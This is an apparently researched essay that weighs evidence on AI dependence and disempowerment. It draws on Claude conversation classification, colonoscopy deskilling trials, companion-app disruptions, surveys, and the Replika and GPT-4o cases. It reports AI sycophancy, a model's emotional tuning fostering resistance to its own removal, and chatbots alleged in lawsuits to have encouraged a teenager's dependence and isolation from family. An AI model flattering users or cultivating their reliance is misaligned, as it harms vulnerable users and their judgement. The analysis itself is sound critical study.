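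Classification errors could bias the numbers in the other direction. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In over 95 percent of test cases, its rating was within one step of a human's, but by that standard a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as a match. Small error rates also matter more when the behavior being counted is rare. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the reported figure for reality distortion.

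Disempowerment was more common in conversations where users were vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. That seems plausible, but the same model rated disempowerment and these four factors from the same text, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on all of them.

Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in low rates. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have expected to find a problem. The published results are hardly flattering to Anthropic, but outsiders can't check them against the conversations, which are private. The researchers published their instructions to the classifier, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot's conversations. Until one does, the rates apply only to Claude, whose users and behavior may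 differ from those of other systems.

### Ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common in the summer, then declined towards the end of the year.

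The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months. People also talked to Claude more about personal matters, which explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5 to about 7 percent, although the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed. The study can't rule this out, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude was becoming more disempowering.

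Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for each of the three forms. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, since people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or judgement, and these users often said that they had. The experiments on sycophancy found a similar preference for flattery, but these ratings came from ordinary users who hadn't been recruited for a study.

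Training on approval won't necessarily make the problem worse, but it may not correct it either. Companies often reward the replies that a separate "preference model" predicts people would favour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to score them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

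### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published less detail about a much larger group of users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. (The same project included the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues.) A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so averages over all users reveal little about the people most likely to be dependent.

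In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. The share of users is five times the share of messages, so the choice of unit matters a lot, and Anthropic's rates per conversation can't be compared with OpenAI's rates per user to judge whose customers are more attached.

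Both companies can see which accounts the conversations come from, so they could follow heavy users for a year and report how many cut back, how many came to use the service for everything, and how many left for a rival. That would be far better evidence about dependence than counts of single conversations.

### Doctors working without AI

Medical records can sometimes show whether people have lost a skill, which conversation records can't. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma was 8 percentage points higher with AI than without.

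In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors used to AI assistance perform without it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the following three months. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years in medicine and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

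Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients examined without AI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI caused the fall, skills built up over decades became less effective within three months.

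The random choice of days doesn't help with this comparison, because both sets of patients had colonoscopies without AI. In effect, Budzyń and colleagues compared one autumn with the following winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, differences in the mix of patients and seasonal differences as other possible explanations. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

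However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, and the reason can greatly affect how often doctors find growths. In a later Norwegian study, doctors found a sizeable growth in 56 percent of patients who were having check-ups after earlier growths or cancer, compared with 30 percent of patients who came because of symptoms. A modest change in the mix of patients could therefore account for some of the difference in Poland.

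It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would do. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods, about six per 100 examinations. They found six cancers before AI arrived and eight afterwards. They may have missed mainly small growths, but the numbers are too low to be sure.

### Did other clinics find the same?

The Norwegian study is the closest thing to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a different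 measure, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Working without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The deskilling in Poland may therefore have been real but temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking it. A doctor who falls into this habit might keep it on days when the system is off and lose it after a few weeks without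 AI, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill.

The Norwegian results do not rule out some deskilling. Among experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. These doctors also gained nothing from using AI, perhaps because some disliked it. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which lasted more than three years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

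Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced the technology, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past work of six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. But the sample was very small, and most trainees improve with time anyway. The evidence that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy now comes from one before-and-after study, while several imperfect studies found no lasting loss. Any loss seems most likely to be temporary, but a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and then tested everyone without it, would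 provide much more convincing evidence.

As with calculators, unassisted performance may matter less if the AI is always on. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre countered that an unsupervised AI system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. None of these colonoscopy studies directly measured whether doctors still notice what the system misses.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks and gave economists a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that takes something away from one group but not from a similar one.

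Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the daily work of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. To estimate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban, they compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere. For example, if Italians' output rose by 2 percent and other Europeans' rose by 5 percent, the estimate would be that the ban reduced Italian output growth by 3 percentage points. This method assumes that output would have changed in the same way in both groups without the ban.

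After the ban, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, as one would expect if ChatGPT had been saving them time. But less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short period. Perhaps they had been spending time on faulty answers from an early chatbot, much as some of Shen and Tamkin's volunteers lost time composing questions.

Few people could have become dependent on ChatGPT by the time Italy banned it, because it was only four months old. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that nobody had reliable data on how widely ChatGPT had spread, and that the ban might have had no systematic effect on productivity. Their estimates average over people who used ChatGPT constantly and people who had never tried it. Italians could also evade the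 block by disguising their location or using another service. The ban therefore shows the effects of restricting AI before many people depended on it. A similar ban in 2026, when AI writes much of the code in some companies, could have very different results.

### Outages of companion apps

Outages happen more often than bans and usually end within hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a Reddit forum for Character.ai users that had about 2.5 million members and normally received around 33 posts an hour. When the service failed on 10 June, posting rose to more than 30 times the usual rate. Across the outages the institute studied, many posts described anxiety, depression, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, which their writers saw as symptoms of withdrawal.

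The surge in posts is poor evidence of dependence. When any popular service fails, people go online to ask whether it has failed for everyone. Thirty times the normal rate is about 1,000 posts an hour, so even if a different person wrote each one, only one member in 2,500 posted in any one hour. The descriptions of withdrawal are better evidence, because people don't usually report losing sleep when a shopping site goes down. But some posters may have been joking or exaggerating, and people who calmly did something else left no record. The institute did not report how long the distress lasted after the service returned.

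### When the change is permanent

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied changes to AI companions that users could not wait out. They identified 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company shut down a companion, altered it or restricted access to it. Half of the changes were made for safety or to comply with rules, the most common reason. For the 19 occasions with enough data, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate the share of each day's posts that expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and similar states. To allow for events that affected everyone, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

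When the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent on average, compared with 6 percent for stress and about 11 percent for suicidal thoughts. The range of uncertainty for the last estimate includes no increase. These are small changes in rates that may be low to begin with. If 2 in 100 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, about 2.2 in 100 would do so afterwards.

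Suicidal expression rose considerably more after a company removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular character or the ability to talk romantically, than after changes that left the relationship intact. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations. Warning users beforehand made no clear difference to their immediate reaction, but an earlier experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that warnings reduced people's sense of loss. Do and colleagues had only 19 occasions to compare, so they could not estimate any of these differences precisely.

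Do and colleagues generally included a change only if users had visibly complained about it, except when people lost all access to the companion. Their sample leaves out changes that users accepted without complaint, so the average reaction looks stronger than it would across all changes. The software can't diagnose anyone. It learned to recognise suicidal expression from a forum for suicidal people, and it might misread a user who writes that the company has killed her companion.

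Some of the distress faded. The increase in stress shrank by about 0.4 percent a day, and at that rate it would have disappeared in about two weeks. The extra loneliness after changes without practical help would have disappeared in about ten days. These figures suggest that most people who stayed on the forums recovered fairly quickly, but the researchers tracked posts, not individuals. Users who found another companion, turned to friends or became too depressed to post would all drop out of the data in the same way.

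## Surveys of users and of experts

Unlike forum posts, surveys can include users who never mention their chatbot in public, and researchers can question the same people again later. Surveys of experts collect forecasts of what AI will do to society, which are a different kind of evidence from users' accounts of their own lives.

### Character.ai users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.ai, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Both times, people reported how large a part the chatbots played in their day, how much they used them for company and confided in them, and how satisfied, lonely and supported they felt.

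The researchers think that heavy users tend to stay heavy users, which leaves them less time with other people and so lowers their well-being. The first step is well supported. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to do so a year later, and they also came to use them more for company and confide in them more. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using the chatbots, and lighter users were more likely to stop. Among the 331 who carried on, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

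The evidence for the other steps is weaker. In the second survey, people who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced contact. A further loss of 0.06 did not run through contact, though this could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link between heavier use and lower well-being, but on these figures it explains less than a third. The whole link is also small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 47th percentile for well-being.

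The surveys also don't show what came first. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots. They also re-ran the analysis with estimates of how much people used chatbots between the surveys. The link with lower well-being remained, but it weakened as the estimates relied more on the first survey. If early use had done lasting harm, the link probably wouldn't have weakened as much.

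About 63 percent of the original participants did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, the recruitment website, and more than 90 percent of those still on it answered. The people who did not return had been happier and had used the chatbots more than those who did. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but this may reflect the loss of happier participants. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they acknowledge that this can't remove every bias. If contented heavy users were especially likely to leave, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is.

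Even with no dropout, a divorce or a lost job could lower someone's well-being and also give them more time to use a chatbot. Random assignment deals with this problem, and most of the trials that assigned people to use a companion chatbot for a few weeks found little effect on loneliness either way.

### Which came first?

The same difficulty affects a much larger Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported on in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

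Suppose one student moves to a new city, knows nobody and starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Another has plenty of friends but enjoys her chatbot so much that she turns down invitations, and by spring the invitations have stopped. If Gallup had called them in May, both would have said they were lonely and used AI as a friend, even though the first turned to the chatbot out of loneliness and the second became lonely because of it.

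Lonely people can also be over-represented among a chatbot's users even when the chatbot makes people less lonely. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people try a chatbot, as do a fifth of the other 800, and the chatbot cures the loneliness of 20 people and harms nobody. Of the 260 users, 80 are still lonely, or 31 percent. Of the 740 non-users, 100 are lonely, or 14 percent. A survey would find users more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though the chatbot had reduced loneliness.

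News reports often describe the link between chatbot use and loneliness as running in only one direction. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) presented *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long survey by Folk and Dunn, as evidence that talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier, although the survey found small links in both directions. A rise or fall in national loneliness is also poor evidence of how chatbots affect it. For example, YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39 to 29 percent between September 2025 and May 2026, while Australians increasingly used chatbots in personal ways, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused the fall.

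Gallup's figures are more useful for judging whether companion users have anyone else. About 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had a strong in-person friendship. By Emerson's account, most of them are therefore not very dependent on the AI for company, although a close friend may not always be available when they want company.

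### What users say they prefer

The results are similar for older users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for social, emotional or personal purposes. The center estimates that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet use chatbots in this way. Of the users surveyed, 59 percent said they would rather talk to friends or family than to their AI companion, 27 percent said they value the two equally and 11 percent said they would rather talk to the AI. That last group is about 3 percent of American adults who use the internet, which would still be millions of people.

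Some users may not want to admit to a stranger that they prefer a chatbot to their family, so the 11 percent figure could be too low. A more basic problem is that people can report only what they notice. They know whether they enjoy talking to a chatbot, but the students in Bastani's experiment did not notice that they had learned less with GPT Base, and Cheng's participants found a flattering chatbot about as objective as a critical one. Self-reports are therefore better evidence about attachment than about lost skills or judgement.

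The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries and found that 43 percent used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. It also found that 38 percent trusted AI to make better decisions for them than their government representatives would, though this may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in AI. The sample averages 15 people per country, which is too few to describe any one country. The project also reports that people trust AI much more than the companies that build it. If so, many users are relying on a product while distrusting the companies that can change it.

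### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* collects the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's answers between rounds. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks independently and could give reasons. In October and November, the researchers showed them the spread of ratings, one another's anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries, and let them revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

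Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But an unsure expert may also move towards the average just because it is the average. Agreement among experts who have seen each other's answers is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among experts who have not.

One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its definition listed possible results of AI making more decisions: people could feel disempowered, become "cognitively enfeebled" or lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life. This combines a feeling, a loss of skill and a loss of power, which can occur separately.

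For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would take no new precautions, and once on the assumption that they would take cost-effective ones. The table compares loss of agency with the five risks that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks as most severe:

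| Risk | Average severity without new precautions (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3.44 at most | 5–10% |

For the estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, an expert could count a risk as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The threshold did not require a permanent loss of human control. A hundred billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and mistakes by people who trusted AI too much might add up to that without any loss of control.

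The experts' comments suggest that they were imagining different things when they rated loss of agency. One cited losses of over $10,000 that had already happened, and another cited suicides linked to people using AI as a therapist. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of AI agents and "not be able to 'just turn it off'". An average of their estimates doesn't correspond to any of these scenarios.

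The rankings are also hard to interpret. Overreliance came 20th in severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Experts skipped subjects they didn't know, so different people rated each risk's severity, and part of the difference may reflect who answered. The severity scale may also suit sudden disasters better than slow losses, because it is easier to picture a cyberattack that costs $100 billion than to put a figure on a generation's weaker judgement.

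Concentration of power, which ranked fourth, is arguably closer to the concerns about dependence than overreliance is. If a few companies own the systems that everyone needs, they have power over their users even when users remain skilled and sceptical.

### Who should prevent it?

The panel rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them only minimal to moderate responsibility for preventing it. For most risks, it assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility here meant an obligation to act, the ability to act, and influence over whether the harm happens.

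Individual experts disagreed about who is most responsible for loss of agency. One put the main responsibility on users and hoped they would learn to think critically before delegating. Another moved developers up to "primarily responsible" because their design decisions come before anyone else's. A third blamed overreliance on businesses that buy a model and ignore the safeguards available for it.

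The panel's majority seems right about prices, memory and flattery, which users can't control. It is less clearly right about skills, because even if a company designs an assistant that leaves some of the work to its user, she still has to practise herself, and she may switch to an assistant that does everything.

### Elon University's canvass

Anderson and Rainie (2026) questioned another group of experts for Elon University between December 2025 and February 2026, in what *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* calls a non-scientific canvass. They invited more than 4,000 people, including executives, academics, officials and activists, about half of whom they had identified for earlier studies. Invitees could pass the link on to others. In all, 386 people answered at least one question, and 251 wrote an answer to an open question.

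Of those who answered, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and about 56 percent thought it would then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording is too broad, because something can influence a decision without controlling it, as a weather forecast does when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. People who expected AI to be useful everywhere could therefore have given the same answer as people who expected it to rule everywhere.

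Anderson and Rainie report that loss of agency was the biggest worry in the written replies, but they don't say how many people raised it. Their question also invited people to discuss new vulnerabilities and what must be done "right now", and people who think AI will change little had less reason to write an essay about coping with it. Some respondents were optimistic, including the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, who expected people to adapt as they had before. On the multiple-choice questions, 53 percent thought most people would be somewhat or very resilient, and 45 percent thought they would be a little resilient or not at all.

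About a quarter of the essay writers who answered a question about language model use said they had used one to help with their essay, so the essays are not all independent evidence of what human experts think.

### Forecasting something that has not happened

Experts judge most reliably when they have made many similar judgements and learned which were wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain can check whether it rains on about one such day in ten. Nobody can check estimates of a society-wide loss of control this way, because it has not happened. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will refute neither an estimate of 10 percent nor one of 0.1 percent.

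The Delphi estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, and the panel's researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. However, the forecasters may know less about AI, and a good record on elections and wars doesn't guarantee good judgement about something unprecedented. The estimates for different risks also can't simply be combined. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent, but the researchers warn against this reading because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

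Expert surveys show that concern about human agency extends well beyond a few theorists. They also record specific reasons for that concern, which others can examine. If an expert predicts that people will lose the ability to check AI's work, researchers can test that prediction within a few years, and her estimate of the probability of catastrophe adds very little to it.

### Contented users and worried experts

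Most users in the Elon survey still prefer human company, and many people welcome AI's help with personal matters. But many experts fear that users are giving up their agency. Both groups could be right, because users mostly describe their own lives now, while experts predict what will happen to everyone. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, for example, each person gains from AI advice while society comes to know less.

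Experts can also mistake a change they dislike for a loss of autonomy. Someone who hands her tax return to an assistant and spends the time with her children may be living more by her own values than before. Several of Elon's experts expected people to accept AI's influence and feel no need to resist it. They may be right, but their theory is hard to disprove if both complaint and contentment count as signs of trouble. Researchers therefore need to test what people can do as well as ask how they feel. Before the price rise, the shopkeeper would have said in any survey that she was satisfied with her assistant. A researcher could have learned more by asking her to prepare one return without it.

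## Cases in which access changed or users were harmed

Companies and governments sometimes withdraw an AI system, which lets researchers observe whether people can manage without it. Users then have to find a substitute, complain or go without, regardless of what they said in earlier surveys. In other cases, families say that a chatbot contributed to a death, and courts have begun to consider who is responsible.

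### Replika's companions turn cold

At the start of February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users for years began changing the subject. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reported that Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the Italian order had prompted the change. On 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

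At the time, about 250,000 people paid for Replika subscriptions, which let them designate the chatbot as a romantic partner. One subscriber, a leatherworker in Denver, told Tong that his companion of three years was now "a shell of her former self". *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) studied how Replika's users judge whether their companions are real. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Rocha said that users mourned the update because it felt like a change of personality.

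De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts. They found no similar jump in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the outcry. The number of users it harmed is harder to estimate, because contented users had little reason to post.

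To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected their company expected to mourn at a level of 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8 for people who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion lowered the figure to 39. In another experiment, users imagined an improvement that let the companion talk to thousands of people and fall in love with hundreds of them. They agreed that it was technically better but still expected to mourn (40, compared with 14 for no change). People often predict their own feelings badly, but these answers fit what Replika users wrote when their companions actually changed.

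The Replika case supports the first claim, that use creates dependence, at least for emotional dependence among committed users. It partly supports the second. Users could delete the app but could not take their companion to another company. Some found alternatives. The man in Denver met a woman online who was grieving for her own chatbot, and they began texting each other.

The removal doesn't look like exploitation, since the company lost goodwill and probably money by it. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. The stronger accusation is about Luka's earlier conduct. Its former head of AI told Tong that the company had promoted sexual content more once it realised that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex. Even if the former head of AI is right, selling people something they want is not exploitation in itself.

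Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined Luka 5 million euros in April 2025 for breaching privacy law. The breaches included having no legal basis for using people's data and a lack of age checks, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. The notice does not address dependence. The Garante's press release, also titled *AI*, mentions a pending court challenge.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

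OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by the count of Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Users then went through these changes:

- **24–28 April 2025:** OpenAI released the sycophantic update and began to withdraw it.
- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from its consumer apps.
- **8 August 2025:** After protests, chief executive Sam Altman said that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o.
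- **September 2025:** OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.
- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, which followed on 13 February.

OpenAI could have stopped the April update before its release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but its release checks did not test for sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the trial users, who liked the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people eventually come to resent flattery. But in Oberman's model, an adviser that gives more weight to later approval also has more reason to build reliance. To avoid this, a company would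 have to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether users' decisions turned out well.

The April episode bears on the third claim only weakly, because OpenAI seems to have gained nothing from the update.

The August removal is stronger evidence of dependence. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of the old model as the biggest complaint on a ChatGPT forum the day after GPT-5's launch. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they used for work had been a mistake.

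*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some users objected to OpenAI's power as well as to losing the model. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52 percent also mentioned rights or choice, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. That sample is small, and people who write about coercion tend to write about rights as well. Still, the complaint is close to Pettit's, because someone else could decide at will what these users were allowed to keep.

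Wu followed the same hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or the relationship and 28 percent said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 2 percent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted any replacement was possible. But people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag for saving the old one.

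When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. The figure suggests that most people had moved on, but it understates the remaining demand. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* reports that GPT-4o had come back only for people who paid $20 a month, so most of ChatGPT's users could not have chosen it. If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1 percent would be 400,000 people.

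Those who remained had some alternatives. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users were making their own substitutes before the retirement. The substitutes may not have felt the same, since the latest fixed version still available to developers dated from November 2024, according to Wu.

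By Locke's test, OpenAI probably did not exploit users when it brought back GPT-4o for $20 a month, because it charged everyone the ordinary subscription price and did not single out the people who would suffer most without the model. But for a lonely person who had used it for free, the effect was much like that of the shopkeeper's price rise.

The episode also shows how attachment can make a system harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. OpenAI gave way within about a day in August but retired the model six months later despite a larger protest, so users' attachment delayed the retirement but did not prevent it.

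### Two lawsuits over deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, along with its founders and Google. *From Reliance to Overreliance* summarises her complaint, which alleges that he became deeply attached to one of the app's characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline.

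In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The company had argued that constitutional free speech protection covers what its chatbots write. The judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case, and she allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product whose design could be defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a finding on whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. By then, Character.ai had stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

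Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, fostered his dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept talking to him when it should have stopped, and that OpenAI rushed the model's release. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit that November. It said that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are the parties' claims, not a court's findings.

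If the families are right, these cases are the most serious examples of the first three claims together. By their account, a young person came to depend on a chatbot, had less and less contact with people who might have challenged it, and used a product whose maker profited from his attention. The third claim would still need proof that the companies exploited that dependence, since a company can be careless about a vulnerable user without trying to exploit him.

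Even if the families won every claim in court, the verdicts would not show how common such harm is. A court decides whether a product contributed to one particular death, and among many millions of users, some will die by suicide whatever software they use. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many similar people used the product, how many of them came to harm, and how many would have come to harm without it. Lawsuits and news reports begin with cases of harm, so they leave out users who were unaffected and those whom a chatbot helped.

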